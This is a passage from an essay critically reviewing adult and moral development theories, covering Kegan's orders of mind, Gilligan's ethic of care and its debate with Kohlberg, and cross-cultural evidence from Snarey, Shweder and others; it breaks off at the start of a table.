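The speed of change is also unclear. Kegan and Lahey describe long plateaus that get longer at each level. But *Toward a New Pluralism in ABE/ESOL Classrooms* (Kegan, Broderick and colleagues, 2001) followed 41 adults from many countries through basic education and English courses in the United States and found that some learners changed considerably. Their later summary, *Toward a New Pluralism in ABE/ESOL Programs* (2002), concludes that learners can significantly change their way of knowing in a short time.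 Both accounts could be true if a year is enough for a few of the small steps between orders.

### A new questionnaire

Ludlow, O'Keefe and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Meaning-Making Among College Students*, tried to replace the interview with a quicker measure. They wrote five short scenarios about a student named John facing an exam question, and five about a young woman named Maria disagreeing with her family. Each set runs from order 2 to order 4. They asked 114 students at a private American university whether they used to approach such situations the way the character does, do so now, or might someday.

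In both sets, the statistical difficulty of the scenarios followed the expected order. An earlier version had not produced that order, and the researchers then reduced seven levels to five, rewrote the situations and changed the answer options. As with Kohlberg's scoring manual, the revisions make the result less independent of the theory. The researchers say that findings from one university may not generalise.

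A simpler explanation may be that the students were mainly distinguishing people who voice their opinions from people who don't. In both sets, the three lowest scenarios lie close together, and so do the two highest, with a wide gap in between. In the scenarios below the gap, John hides his disagreement with the professor and Maria mostly keeps hers from her family, while in those above it they both speak up.

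Maria's second scenario shows the problem most clearly. She is happy to help things go smoothly, keeps her rare disagreements to herself, and says that voicing them isn't very important to her. In the fourth scenario, which Ludlow and colleagues rank two levels higher, she finds some issues too important to let go and is learning to express herself. But a woman could think carefully about her family, decide that peace matters more than having her say, and describe herself much as Maria does in the second scenario.

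The answer options also presuppose development. Each one places an approach in the student's past, present or possible future, so a student who understood an approach but had never used it and never wanted to would have no accurate answer to choose.

### How many adults reach each order

Kegan's *In Over Our Heads* (1994) estimates, in a sentence that Ignelzi quotes, that around half to two-thirds of adults at any given moment appear not to have fully reached order 4, the self-authoring order. Readers of Kegan often repeat that most adults never become self-authoring, but the estimate does not show how many never do, because some of those adults will reach order 4 later. It rests on several studies that used his model, and his research with graduate students pointed the same way. Graduate students do not represent adults in general. If the other samples were also well educated, and education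 raises scores, the true proportion below order 4 could be higher.

*The True Challenge of Generating Continual Quality Improvement* (Torbert, 1992) reports a larger set of results, combining six studies of 497 managers who had taken Loevinger's test. About 64 per cent of the junior managers and 48 per cent of the senior ones scored below the stage Torbert calls Achiever. If we treat Achiever as roughly equivalent to self-authoring, 58 per cent of the whole group had not reached self-authoring, which is within Kegan's range. But Torbert used a different test, and managers are no more typical of adults than graduate students are.

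Later versions of the estimate are looser. Kegan told EVOLVE that about a third of adults are at the socialized level (order 3). *How Adults Grow*, a page from Kegan's organisation Minds at Work, puts the majority at that level or in transition to it. Taken literally, this would place most adults at or below order 3, whereas Kegan's 1994 estimate also counted people moving from order 3 to order 4. The page gives no sample to support the change.

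### One line or several

Loevinger used the term ego development for a broad kind of maturity that includes impulse control, complexity of thought and ways of relating to other people. The psychologist Michael Commons proposed a narrower measure, hierarchical complexity, which ranks tasks by how many layers of simpler operations a person has to coordinate. By this measure, someone can perform at a high level in engineering and a much lower one in family life. Kegan is closer to Loevinger, because he thinks that how people understand knowledge is directly connected to how they understand other people and themselves.

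Thomas Jordan, a researcher who has followed this field for decades, doubts that all aspects of development advance together. In an email exchange published as *Deconstructing Developmental Constructs* (Jordan and Murray, 2020), he accepts that complexity of thought and ego development go together fairly well at the earlier stages. But he thinks the latest stages involve a separate ability to notice one's thoughts and desires without identifying with them, which people who think quite simply can have and people who think in very complex ways can lack.

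Tom Murray, who works on a related stage model, replies that statistical studies of ego development repeatedly find a single factor. But he concedes that the scoring treats every item the same way, so the data could hardly reveal separate abilities. His better argument is that real tasks such as raising a child use many abilities at once, and that testing each ability alone may be artificial. That is a good reason for a coach to use one broad measure, but it doesn't show that the abilities develop in one sequence. A woman might question her father's theology freely and still be unable to tell him that she won't come on Sunday, which makes it hard to say at which of Kegan's orders she holds his faith.

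The evidence is thinnest for order 5. Berger says interviewers very rarely see it, and none of Torbert's 497 managers reached his highest stage. Researchers have too few people at order 5 to establish that everyone who reaches it passes through order 4 first. Murray agrees with Jordan that the field needs much more evidence.

### Schooling, speech and independence

Bachkirova warns that verbal fluency, education and social background can interfere with scores. The interview seems especially prone to this because it pushes people until they struggle for words. One of Berger's participants asked for a quiet minute because nothing he said captured what he meant. A person who often discusses her inner life will have more to say at that moment that a scorer can use.

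Kegan and Lahey reply that complexity of mind is not IQ, and Murray notes that ego development correlates with IQ at well below 0.5. This answers the charge that the tests measure intelligence, but people can also learn to speak reflectively. One of Berger's cases suggests that such practice is not enough to earn a high score. Jan, a senior executive, had been in therapy for more than ten years and had worked with a coach for three, but Berger still judged that Jan's idea of loyalty came from someone else.

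Another objection is that self-authorship is just the Western ideal of the independent individual. In *In Over Our Heads*, Kegan answers that people can have a "separate" or a "connected" style at every order. A self-authoring woman may care about her family more than anything else and consult them about every decision. Unlike someone at order 3, she can decide how much weight to give their wishes. A man at order 3 may be cold and competitive because everyone around him admires that. Kegan is right that independence of judgment differs from emotional distance, and critics who confuse them have misread him. But some people think a daughter should not be the final judge of what she owes her parents, and his answer gives them no reason to change their minds.

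Kegan and Lahey also conclude too quickly that groupthink, in which team members withhold doubts to support their leader, comes from complexity of mind. Researchers had linked it to concern about saving face in Asian cultures, but Kegan and Lahey point out that it is just as common in Texas and Toronto. This comparison shows that Asian cultures are not uniquely prone to groupthink, but it doesn't explain why any particular person kept quiet. One team member may be unable to imagine disagreeing, while another may have weighed doubts about the plan against the leader's dignity and decided to protect the leader.

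### Can a scorer ignore what people believe?

Suppose a participant says, "I decide for myself what my faith requires." A scorer may take this as a sign of order 4, because the speaker treats her own judgment as the authority. But the sentence also expresses a religious belief that some churches teach and others reject, and she may be repeating it from her minister as faithfully as Mike repeated Rogers. Another participant may say that he obeys his church even when he disagrees, and then explain that he has compared its record with his own and trusts it more. He sounds socialized at first, but he has examined his obedience and chosen it. A skilled interviewer could discover how both participants hold their beliefs by asking more questions, so form and content can often be separated.

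A believer who says that he never chose his faith is a harder case. He thinks God has a claim on him, and that calling his obedience his own decision would get the relationship backwards. He can describe other ways of life accurately and has considered them. Kegan's most consistent reply would be that what matters is the man's ability to examine his faith, whether or not he regards himself as its author. But Berger describes the self-authored mind as generating its own standards, and scorers look for what people take responsibility for. A scorer who relies on those signs will rank him below a man who says that his values are his own. The two men disagree about who has the final authority over a person's values, which is itself a moral and religious question.

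Berger's work with Jan shows how easily a change in how a person holds a value can be confused with a change in the value's content. Jan was furious with employees who called their doctors or nannies during working hours. Her idea of loyalty came from a mentor she had learned from more than thirty years earlier. Berger suggested that she write her own definition, and Jan soon arrived at one that was more inclusive and less attached to what her mentor had valued. The progress Berger reports is largely a change in what loyalty required, though Jan may well have begun to hold loyalty differently too. According to Kegan's theory, Jan would have developed just as much if she had examined her mentor's strict standard and kept it.

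Kegan himself has blurred the line between how people hold values and which values they hold. He told EVOLVE that the self-authoring mind makes it possible to move beyond tribalism and create categories such as human rights and law. He also cited polls in which most Americans would restrict free speech as evidence that many of them lack the maturity to understand their constitution. But the polls measured opinions about free speech, and someone at any order could favour restrictions. In the same interview he placed Barack Obama, at least early in his presidency, above the self-authoring level and Donald Trump at the instrumental one, though he admitted that such judgments are risky.

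If Kegan can slip from form to content, a participant in the moral graph trial is even more likely to do so. The participant has only a few sentences to read and can't ask questions, while a trained scorer has the transcript of an interview lasting an hour or more.

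## Gilligan: care as a different path, not a lower stage

Kohlberg and Kegan both treat independent judgment as a sign of growth. The American psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg at Harvard, thought that psychologists had taken this ideal from men's lives and faulted women for not matching it. Gilligan pointed out a paradox in her article *In a Different Voice* (1985, first published in 1977). Society had long called women good because they cared about other people's needs, yet Kohlberg treated the same trait as a sign of incomplete development.

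In 1969 Kohlberg and a colleague described Stage 3, the stage of good relations, as typical of women and adequate for the conflicts women faced. He expected women to advance once they had to solve problems outside their relationships. Gilligan proposed that many of them were already following a different path. People with a justice orientation see a moral problem as one of rights and fairness, while those with a care orientation see it as one of needs, relationships and responsibility, so they ask who will be hurt and who ought to help.

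### Jake and Amy

In her 1982 book, also called *In a Different Voice*, Gilligan compares how two eleven-year-olds answer the Heinz dilemma. Jake is sure Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. He treats the dilemma as a kind of maths problem about people. Amy thinks Heinz shouldn't steal, but also that his wife shouldn't die. If he went to prison, his wife might get sicker with nobody to help her, so Amy suggests that he borrow the money or talk to the druggist until they find another way. The interviewer keeps repeating the question, and Amy sounds less and less certain. On Kohlberg's scale, her answers score about a full stage below Jake's.

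Gilligan argues that Amy is answering a different question from Jake. Jake considers whether Heinz may steal, while Amy assumes that Heinz must do something and considers how he can do it without harming anyone. A defender of Kohlberg could fairly reply that Amy has ignored part of the story, since the druggist has already refused to wait for his money, and that researchers have to rule out easy solutions to learn how people rank life against property. But searching for a solution in which nobody loses is also a moral skill, and Amy gets no credit for it under Kohlberg's scoring.

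*An Ethic of Care* (Larrabee, 1993) collects much of the dispute that followed, including a reply in which Gilligan describes Amy and Jake at fifteen. By then each used both orientations. Amy had risen a full stage because she could now solve the problem in terms of justice. Jake had come to see Heinz and the druggist as two people whose actions depended on their circumstances, but this did not raise his score.

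The contrast illustrates what Kohlberg's scorers reward, but it can't show how girls and boys differ. Greeno and Maccoby (1986) point out that the book's evidence about children's moral thinking consists of quotations from four children.

### Women deciding about abortion

Gilligan wanted to know how people reason about choices they actually face. She began with Harvard students facing the Vietnam draft. In 1973 the draft ended and the US Supreme Court legalised abortion, so she turned to women who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy. (The moral graph paper also highlights a value voiced by women who had considered abortion.) Clinics and counselling services referred 29 women of different ages, races and social classes. Twenty-one chose abortion, four decided to have the baby, one miscarried and three remained undecided. Gilligan asked them about the decision and then gave them three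 of Kohlberg's dilemmas. She used their answers to describe three levels of care, with a transition between each level and the next.

At the first level, a woman thinks about her own survival. One eighteen-year-old said she hadn't thought anything about her pregnancy except that she didn't want it. In the transition that follows, a woman begins to criticise this outlook as selfish. A seventeen-year-old had been pleased to be pregnant because she was lonely and wanted someone to look after. She then realised how much a child would need from her, decided on an abortion, and said she was becoming more mature in how she made decisions.

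At the second level, a woman equates goodness with caring for others, often at her own expense. A twenty-five-year-old had ended a pregnancy she wanted to continue, for the sake of her lover and his wife and children. She told herself she had no choice, then blamed him, and later recognised that the decision had been hers. In the second transition, a woman asks whether counting her own needs is really selfish. A married Catholic woman of twenty-four, pregnant again two months after giving birth, believed that abortion took a life. She came to think that a good decision had to be honest about what she was doing and what she wanted.

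At the third level, a woman applies the rule against hurting people to everyone, including herself. Another twenty-five-year-old had learned from her mother that a good person works hard, is patient and sacrifices herself. She came to think goodness also included honesty and a sense of her own worth. She still saw her abortion as ending a life, which she considered serious, and she tried to leave her lover while hurting him as little as possible.

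### Another ladder

Gilligan's levels also form a developmental sequence, which she says follows the usual progression from a self-centred view, through society's view, to a universal one. She objected to the content of Kohlberg's stages, but not to ranking moral outlooks by maturity. A woman who has thought hard about motherhood and concluded that her children's needs should always come before her own would probably rank at Gilligan's second level.

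People who hold that view could accuse Gilligan of the mistake she found in Kohlberg. In her 2014 lecture *Revisiting “In a Different Voice”*, Gilligan recalls that the women's movement was at its height when she did the interviews and was encouraging women to see themselves as authorities on their own experience. Most of the women she interviewed were not directly involved, but she says the movement was in the air. Her third level may therefore partly describe what American women were learning to value in the 1970s.

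Gilligan's evidence for the order of her levels is also much weaker than Kohlberg's for his. He and his colleagues followed the same people for twenty years, whereas she compared different women and wrote that only longitudinal studies could confirm her sequence. In the lecture she calls the study exploratory, not statistical. The philosopher Bill Puka notes that she did not observe any woman pass through all three levels. He suggests that the levels are mainly ways of coping with sexism. A woman whose lover has abandoned her may think only of protecting herself because that is sensible at the time, even if she could already reason more generously long before. This would explain why some of the women in Gilligan's study returned to worrying about survival after a disappointment.

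The seventeen-year-old's account is still useful evidence about judgments that one value is wiser than another. She compared an old way of choosing with a new one, much as the narrator of a transition story does, and preferred the new one because she had overlooked what a child would need when using the old one. She could give this reason without knowing about Gilligan's levels or believing that other women pass through them.

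The psychologist Eva Skoe later turned the levels into a test, the Ethic of Care Interview. Participants discuss a dilemma from their own lives and three set dilemmas about relationships, and a scorer places them at one of the three levels or in a transition between levels. Researchers can use the test to measure care in men as well as women. Its highest level is a balance between one's own needs and other people's, so a researcher who used it instead of Kohlberg's interview would still be ranking people on a developmental scale.

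### Four separate claims

People often run four claims together under Gilligan's name:

- Women score lower than men on Kohlberg's interview.
- Kohlberg's all-male sample biased his theory.
- His scorers mark care reasoning down.
- Morality has two orientations, and a scale of justice reasoning measures only one.

Some of these can be true while others are false. For instance, if men and women rely on care equally, a scale that ignores care will miss something important about both without giving women lower scores.

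### Do women score lower?

In her 1977 article, Gilligan cited several studies in which girls or women tended to score at Stage 3 while boys or men more often reached Stage 4. The psychologist Lawrence Walker (1984) reviewed the research that had used Kohlberg's interview. Later writers give various totals for this review, but Walker's own tables list 108 samples with about 8,000 participants. Males clearly scored higher in only eight of the samples. In childhood and early adolescence, the few differences favoured girls. When Walker combined all the results, he found no significant difference between the sexes.

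The developmental psychologist Diana Baumrind (1986) objected that this combination was misleading. Gilligan's criticism was about the higher stages, which children seldom reach, so only the studies of adults could test it. Four of Walker's 21 adult samples showed a significant difference, and all four favoured men. If men and women scored alike, we would expect only about one such result by chance. Baumrind also argued that one of Walker's statistical tests was likely to miss real differences, because stage scoring gives so many participants identical scores.

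Walker concluded that education and work, not gender, probably accounted for the gap in the adult results. In most of these samples, the men had careers and most of the women were housewives. In one of them, only 6 per cent of the women had jobs, and the difference disappeared when the researcher retested the same people.

Baumrind thought that controlling for education concealed the problem. If people reach the highest stages mainly by going to graduate school, the interview may be measuring how well they have absorbed the values of educated Westerners. She reanalysed interviews with 303 parents in the San Francisco area. Men scored higher overall and among parents with at least a master's degree, but women scored higher among those with two years of college or less. Education was related to men's scores but hardly at all to women's.

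Walker replied in 1986 and stood by his conclusion. He has the better case on the narrow question of whether women score lower, since Baumrind's own results show no general disadvantage for women. Her question of why a measure of moral maturity should depend so much on schooling is still a good one, but it concerns class and culture at least as much as gender.

Results from Rest's Defining Issues Test, in which people rate considerations supplied to them, also don't support the idea that women score lower. Stephen Thoma combined results from many samples in 1986 and found that women scored slightly higher than men. Gender accounted for less than 0.5 per cent of the variation in scores, and education accounted for far more.

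Gilligan replied that Walker had missed her point. She had twice reported finding no sex difference on Kohlberg's measure, and she was interested in how people choose to frame moral problems, not in how well they reason about justice when asked to. This is a reasonable defence of her later position, but she had begun by treating women's lower scores as a fact that needed explaining, so Walker was answering an argument she had made.

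### Did the all-male sample bias the theory?

Kohlberg based his stages on interviews with boys and young men, and Walker accepts that this threatens the theory's generality. He adds that nobody had shown that women pass through the stages in a different order, and that we can't know whether Kohlberg would have found the same stages if he had started with women. Later studies of women can't fully settle the matter, because scorers can only match women's answers to the kinds of reasoning already in the scoring manual.

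Gilligan says that she needs only one example to show that psychologists have overlooked a way of thinking. She is right, but one example cannot show that they overlooked it because they had studied only males. Kohlberg's choice of dilemmas could explain the omission just as well. He later wrote that he had assumed from the beginning that morality was about rights and duties, and had designed his interview accordingly. If he had asked an equal number of girls the same questions, he might have arrived at much the same stages.

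Gilligan's own study has a similar weakness. She compared women talking about real pregnancies with males talking about hypothetical thefts, so the differences could come from the situation or the speaker's sex. She acknowledged this at the end of her article and left later researchers to separate the two.

### Do scorers mark care reasoning down?

This charge has more support, at least against the early versions of the scoring. Kohlberg's definition of Stage 3 combines a wish to help people with a need for their approval. Someone who helps a neighbour without caring what anyone thinks could therefore end up in the same category as someone who helps to be liked.

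Walker reports that Constance Holstein scored a set of interviews with an early manual and later rescored them with a newer one. The women's most common stage rose from 3 to 4, while the men's stayed at 4. The interviews were the same, so the old manual must have been underrating some of the women's answers. One of Kohlberg's collaborators said that the revisions should stop scorers from marking people down for talking about love and relationships. Zella Luria (1986), a psychologist who criticised Gilligan's methods, adds that Kohlberg's group later published an example of how to score caring answers at every stage.

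A scorer can stop penalising care without giving it full credit. One woman in the abortion study decided the Heinz dilemma by comparing harms. The druggist would lose some money if Heinz stole the drug, but Heinz's wife would die without it. She did not appeal to a general priority of life over property. Several of the women had a postconventional view of what morality is, but in 1976 Kohlberg judged that none of them reasoned from principles about his dilemmas. The final manual may treat such answers more generously, but Kohlberg and two colleagues conceded in 1984 that it still did not fully assess this side of moral thinking.

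### Are there two orientations, and do they follow gender?

Gilligan's colleagues developed ways of counting the justice and care considerations in what people say. The philosophers Owen Flanagan and Kathryn Jackson (1987) summarise the results. Most people mention both kinds, but more than two-thirds draw at least three-quarters of their considerations from one of them. The Heinz dilemma draws out justice reasoning from both sexes, and stories about attachment draw out more care reasoning from both. Gilligan describes another study in which sixty boys and girls discussed some of Aesop's fables. The children could use either orientation and explain why one gave a better solution.

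*Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (Jaffee and Hyde, 2000) combined the research on how men and women differ. It reported each difference as *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores are spread. Women used care more, with a *d* of 0.28 (written as −0.28 in the paper, where a minus sign means women scored higher), and men used justice more, with a *d* of 0.19.

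If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, these figures mean that the groups overlap almost completely:

| | Care (*d* = 0.28) | Justice (*d* = 0.19) |
|---|---|---|
| Group with the higher average | Women | Men |
| Share of that group above the other group's average (50% would mean no difference) | 61% | 58% |
| Chance that a random member of that group outscores a random member of the other | 58% | 55% |
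| Overlap between the two curves | 89% | 92% |

Guessing a person's moral orientation from their sex would be only a little more accurate than chance. Jaffee and Hyde conclude that their findings do not strongly support the idea that women predominantly use care and men predominantly use justice. The study features they examined explained only about a sixth of the variation in results, so the sex difference may be larger in some groups for reasons they did not identify.

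Gilligan wrote in her 1982 book that she identified the different voice by its theme, not by gender, and in *Moral Injury and the Ethic of Care* (2014) she calls it a human voice. Readers had some reason to think she was describing women, since her 1977 article was subtitled "Women's Conceptions of Self and of Morality", but her later description fits the evidence better.

### Kohlberg's reply

Kohlberg at first thought Gilligan was writing about personality, not morality. He later accepted that care was a moral matter but gave it a smaller place. He held that morality in the strict sense concerns what everyone could impartially agree to, while care concerns special obligations to family and friends. One of his examples of a personal moral choice was a woman's decision to divorce.

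The political theorist Joan Tronto (1987) uses the same example against Kohlberg. A woman can treat divorce as a personal choice only because her society permits it. Where everyone agrees that divorce is wrong, she has no such choice. Public rules therefore determine which questions count as private, so Kohlberg can't assume that a question is minor just because it arises at home.

Kohlberg also argued that care depends on justice. He thought special obligations build on general duties we owe to everyone, and that at Stage 6 justice and care merge in the single principle of treating people as ends. Flanagan and Jackson answer that Kohlberg had found nobody at Stage 6, so he had no evidence for this merger. They also argue that how to help a depressed friend depends on what both people are like and how they usually get on, and that a general rule about duties would contribute little. They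 add, following the philosopher Annette Baier, that justice depends on care too. Children learn to trust people and keep promises because someone has looked after them, and no society could remain just for long without loving parents.

Kohlberg is more convincing when he says that care can go wrong without justice. A father may act from love when he gives his child a job that another applicant deserved. Flanagan and Jackson agree that care needs fairness to keep it from becoming favouritism, but think fairness needs care just as much.

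Flanagan and Jackson also criticize Gilligan for comparing the two orientations to an ambiguous picture that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, but never as both at once. Moral thinking takes time, so a person can consider both orientations. Heinz can steal the drug because the dying woman is his wife, and also because anyone's life matters more than the druggist's profit. Flanagan and Jackson doubt that two orientations are enough, because neither has an obvious place for courage, moderation or personal integrity. They also want Gilligan to say more about how good care differs from bad care, such as helping a friend do something harmful.

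### Whose voice is it?

The anthropologist Carol Stack (1986) objected that Gilligan had based her account mainly on white, middle-class American women. Among the black Americans Stack studied, who had moved back from northern cities to the rural South, women and men alike spoke of their obligations to relatives and their commitment to the community. She suggested that economic hardship had given both sexes a similar experience of work and class, and with it a similar moral vocabulary. Her analysis was preliminary, and she had collected the interviews for another purpose. Even so, the men she interviewed spoke about morality much as Gilligan expected women to.

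Tronto's more general explanation is that people may learn an ethic of care from having little power or from the work of looking after others. Gilligan herself had suggested that some women were reluctant to judge because they depended on men's protection and felt unable to change anything. Tronto cites interviews in which black Americans stressed respect and generosity and described the white majority as greedy and self-involved. She calls this evidence circumstantial, and knew of no one who had tested minority groups with Gilligan's method. If she is right, privileged men may lack a moral skill because other people have done the caring for them.

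Gilligan's charges, then, mostly fail as claims about gender. Women do not generally score lower on Kohlberg's interview, nobody has shown that the absence of girls from his sample distorted the stages, and men and women differ only slightly in how much they use care reasoning. The old manual did underrate some women's answers, but the revision seems to have corrected much of this. But her charge that his scale leaves out a large part of moral thinking holds up, and Kohlberg conceded it. Including more women in his sample would not have been enough to correct that omission, because a man who reasons as Amy did would lose just as much credit.

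## Cultural and political critics: whose ideal stands at the top

Stack criticised Gilligan for generalising from white, middle-class Americans. Kohlberg faced the same objection on a larger scale, because he claimed that his stages describe moral development in every society. When he first made this claim, his evidence from outside the United States came mainly from boys in Taiwan, Mexico and Turkey. The American scholar Elizabeth Simpson replied in *Moral Development Research* (1974) that so few cultures could not support the claim. She argued that the top stages express the ideals of one Western philosophical tradition, and that the interview favours people who are used to arguing abstractly about imaginary problems.

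In his 1982 review of Kohlberg's collected essays, "Liberalism as Destiny", the anthropologist Richard Shweder accused Kohlberg of presenting one political outlook as the one every rational person would eventually reach. Shweder doubted that reason alone leads there, because someone can reason flawlessly from the premise that duties come before rights, or that a person's place in a family matters more than what all people have in common.

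These critics object to Kohlberg's highest stages, though they can concede that small children everywhere fear punishment and older children everywhere want approval. In their view, his postconventional thinker is simply the ideal citizen of a liberal, urban society with good schools. Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, trace part of this ideal to Kant, for whom morality means following formal rules out of duty and has nothing to do with a person's own goals.

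### What two reviews found

The psychologist John Snarey tested Kohlberg's claim in 1985 by reviewing 45 studies from 27 countries. The lower stages appeared almost everywhere. In the studies that followed people over time, participants skipped stages or fell back no more often than measurement error would explain. Postconventional reasoning was rare everywhere. It appeared in some urban samples outside the West, including Indian and Israeli ones, but in none of the eight tribal or village societies. Sachdeva, Singh and Medin (2011), in *Culture and the quest for universal principles in moral reasoning*, report Snarey's explanation that Kohlberg had developed his model largely with urban populations and had built a bias into it.

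Snarey also found moral principles that Kohlberg's scoring manual did not cover. Some Indian participants appealed to the unity of all life, including animals and plants. Members of Israeli kibbutzim appealed to the equality and happiness of the whole community. In Ladakh, in northern India, Buddhist monks scored lower than laypeople, and the researchers concluded that Kohlberg's model could not adequately represent principles of cooperation and nonviolence. The monks may have been poor moral reasoners, but they had studied ethics for years, so a scale that ranks them below their neighbours needs some independent support.

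An elder of the Maisin people in Papua New Guinea rejected Kohlberg's question about what one man should do and answered that the village should have acted earlier. The cognitive scientist Rebecca Saxe quotes his view of a man who steals because nobody would help him: "we had caused that problem." His answer shows a wide view of who is responsible, but it has no obvious match in Kohlberg's scoring manual.

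John Gibbs, Snarey and two colleagues returned to the question in 2007, reviewing 75 studies from 23 countries that used a questionnaire Gibbs had helped develop. It asks people how important it is to keep a promise, save a life or obey the law, and why, without presenting any dilemmas. The reviewers again found that reasoning changes with age in a similar direction across cultures, and that people in different countries largely agree that these things matter. But Gibbs considers Stages 3 and 4 mature, and his questionnaire does not measure anything higher.

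The two reviews therefore support different parts of Kohlberg's claim:

| Part of the claim | Snarey (1985) | Gibbs and colleagues (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| The lower stages appear in every society | Supports it | Supports it |
| People go through the stages in the same order | Supports it, with fewer studies that followed the same people | Supports it up to Stage 4, mainly from differences between age groups |
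| Development everywhere leads towards postconventional reasoning | Leaves it open, with no cases in eight folk societies | Does not test it |
| Kohlberg's manual covers every sound moral principle | Counts against it | Does not test it |

Kohlberg's defenders usually stress the second row. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, conclude that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development* cites data from over 30 societies for a single sequence in which only the end points vary. The defenders mean that some people stop earlier in the same sequence, whereas the critics think that some people follow a different one. The finding that everyone starts out alike can't settle which side is right.

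### Why a stage might be missing

A defender of Kohlberg can argue that villagers' low scores may reflect a lack of schooling and do not prove that his higher stages are a Western prejudice, just as a village where no one knows algebra does not prove that algebra is one. Scores rise with education wherever researchers have looked, and most of the village participants had little schooling. Translation could also hide good reasoning. An interviewer who does not know the local words for duty may miss the point of an answer, and a story about a druggist who owns a patentable cure may make little sense to people who share medicine with their relatives.

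The appeal to translation helps Kohlberg less than it seems to. If bad interviewing can hide postconventional reasoning, then low scores are weak evidence that villagers lack it, but nobody has shown that they have it. Snarey thought the interview was reasonably fair when researchers adapted the stories and used the participants' own language, which makes bad translation a less plausible explanation for low scores.

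The comparison with algebra also assumes what the critics dispute. We can show a villager that algebra works by using it to solve a problem the villager already wants solved. Kohlberg would likewise have to show that postconventional reasoning solves a moral problem that the villagers recognise.

The psychologist Carolyn Edwards, who worked in Kenya in the early 1970s, connects Kohlberg's stages with the kind of society people live in (*Societal Complexity and Moral Development*, 1975). Elders who settle a quarrel over a cow know both families and will go on living beside them, so they need to restore good relations, which is a Stage 3 concern. A judge in a national court deals with strangers and needs rules that apply to all of them. Harkness, Edwards and Super (1981) report that Stages 5 and 6 do not appear among traditional adults in small face-to-face communities, and that none of these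 adults reason mainly at Stage 4.

Rest and colleagues came close to accepting this. They distinguish macromorality, which concerns laws and institutions, from micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with in person, and say that Kohlberg's theory is mainly useful for the first. On that reading, a higher stage is better for reasoning about laws and institutions. If a mining company claims the village's land, the elders may need arguments about rights that officials in the capital will accept. But this would not show that the elders had settled quarrels badly before the company arrived, or that arguments about rights would have settled them better.

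### Mature reasoning of another kind

Most of the findings so far show only that the highest stage is absent, so defenders of the theory can always reply that people have not yet reached it. The critics' case is stronger if they can find people who reason carefully, question custom and still reach a different ideal.

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987), in *Culture and Moral Development*, interviewed Brahman and "Untouchable" adults and children aged five to thirteen in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar, and compared them with people in Chicago. They described dozens of actions and asked whether each was wrong, whether it would be wrong anywhere, and whether people could change the rule if they wanted to. In one case, a man's eldest son had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. Brahmans considered this one of the most serious offences on the list and thought it would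 be wrong everywhere. The Americans saw nothing wrong with it.

According to the psychologist Elliot Turiel, even young children distinguish moral rules, which forbid harm and injustice, from conventions such as not chewing gum in class, which an authority could change. In Bhubaneswar, both children and adults treated many rules about food, dress and ritual as part of an unalterable moral order. This conflicts with Kohlberg's theory, which would lead us to expect people to confuse morality with convention in childhood and later learn to separate them.

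Turiel and his colleagues replied that the two groups differed over facts more than values. The Brahmans believed that the son's behaviour would harm his father's soul, and an American who believed the same would probably condemn the son too. This reply works well for the haircut case and reduces the disagreement considerably, but it works less well for offences in which people see no victim.

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) presented people in Brazil and the United States with stories about harmless but disgusting or disrespectful acts. Students at elite universities were unusual in judging the acts to be matters of convention or personal preference. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, judged them morally wrong, and their emotional reactions predicted these judgments better than their beliefs about whether anyone had been hurt. The finding shows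 that many people consider more than harm morally relevant, but not that they are right to do so. Disgust has supported some terrible moral judgments, and a defender of Kohlberg could say that the students had learned to distrust it.

Shweder's theoretical argument is better evidence for a second endpoint. He and his co-authors divided Kohlberg's idea of postconventional morality into features that any rational moral code must have and features that are optional. A rational code must appeal to something beyond custom, forbid arbitrary harm, and treat like cases alike. It need not start from rights rather than duties, picture society as a collection of separate individuals, treat people's similarities as more important than their differences, or leave God out. They argued that Kohlberg had included these optional features in his definition of maturity.

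The case of a Hindu man whom Shweder and Nancy Much call Babaji illustrates the argument. In a long interview, he maintained that Heinz must not steal, even to save his wife, because theft is a sin whose consequences follow a person into later lives. Kohlberg's system placed him at the conventional level, but Shweder and Much thought he was reasoning from a principle that no society had made or could repeal. Someone who does not believe in rebirth will find his conclusion hard to accept, but that disagreement is about what the world is like, and a low stage score makes it look like a flaw in his reasoning.

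Vasudev and Hummel (1987) offer a more direct test, because they interviewed educated urban Indians, whose answers could not plausibly be explained by lack of schooling. They found Kohlberg's stages in the expected order and some postconventional reasoning among the adults. But they also heard principled arguments that his manual could not score. Several relied on *ahimsa*, the duty not to harm any living thing by thought, word or deed, which is hard to describe as obedience to the established order, since Gandhi made it the basis of his resistance to British rule. The interviews therefore support Kohlberg's claim that people outside the West can reason from principles, but count against his claim to have identified those principles.

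### A wedding or a stolen ticket

Joan Miller and David Bersoff (1992) studied conflicts between justice and duties to particular people. In Saxe's retelling of one dilemma, Mike is best man at a friend's wedding and is carrying the rings. A thief has taken his wallet and tickets, nobody will lend him money, and the last bus that could get him there leaves in five minutes. A well-dressed stranger has left a coat on a bench with a ticket in the pocket. In Mysore, in southern India, 85 per cent of adults and 98 per cent of children said Mike should take the ticket. Most Americans of all ages said he should not.

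These percentages alone don't count against Kohlberg, because he ranked the reasons people gave rather than their verdicts, but the reasons differed too. Americans said that a society could not function if everyone took what they needed. Indians said that Mike was obligated to his friend, and that missing the ceremony would do far more harm than the loss of a ticket. Miller and Bersoff found that Indians tended to see such duties as morally binding, while Americans more often saw helping a friend as a personal choice.

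Kohlberg's scorers might place the Indian answer at Stage 3, since it concerns what a good friend does. But if the answer were childish, most people in Mysore should have outgrown it by adulthood. Adults there give it less often than children do, by 13 percentage points, but a large majority still give it. Kohlberg could say that these adults had stopped at Stage 3. He would then need to show what they had failed to understand, and weighing a large harm against a small one is not obviously a failure of understanding.

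### Three ethics with their own courses

From the interviews in Bhubaneswar, Shweder and his colleagues developed a broader account of what people moralise. They describe three ethics, each with its own view of what a person is. Most people use more than one. Consider a daughter who is thinking of giving up a job abroad to look after her sick father. The table gives a reason from each ethic, together with the course of development that the psychologist Lene Jensen has proposed for it:

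| Ethic | What a person is | A reason for the daughter to go home | How its use changes with age |
|---|---|---|---|
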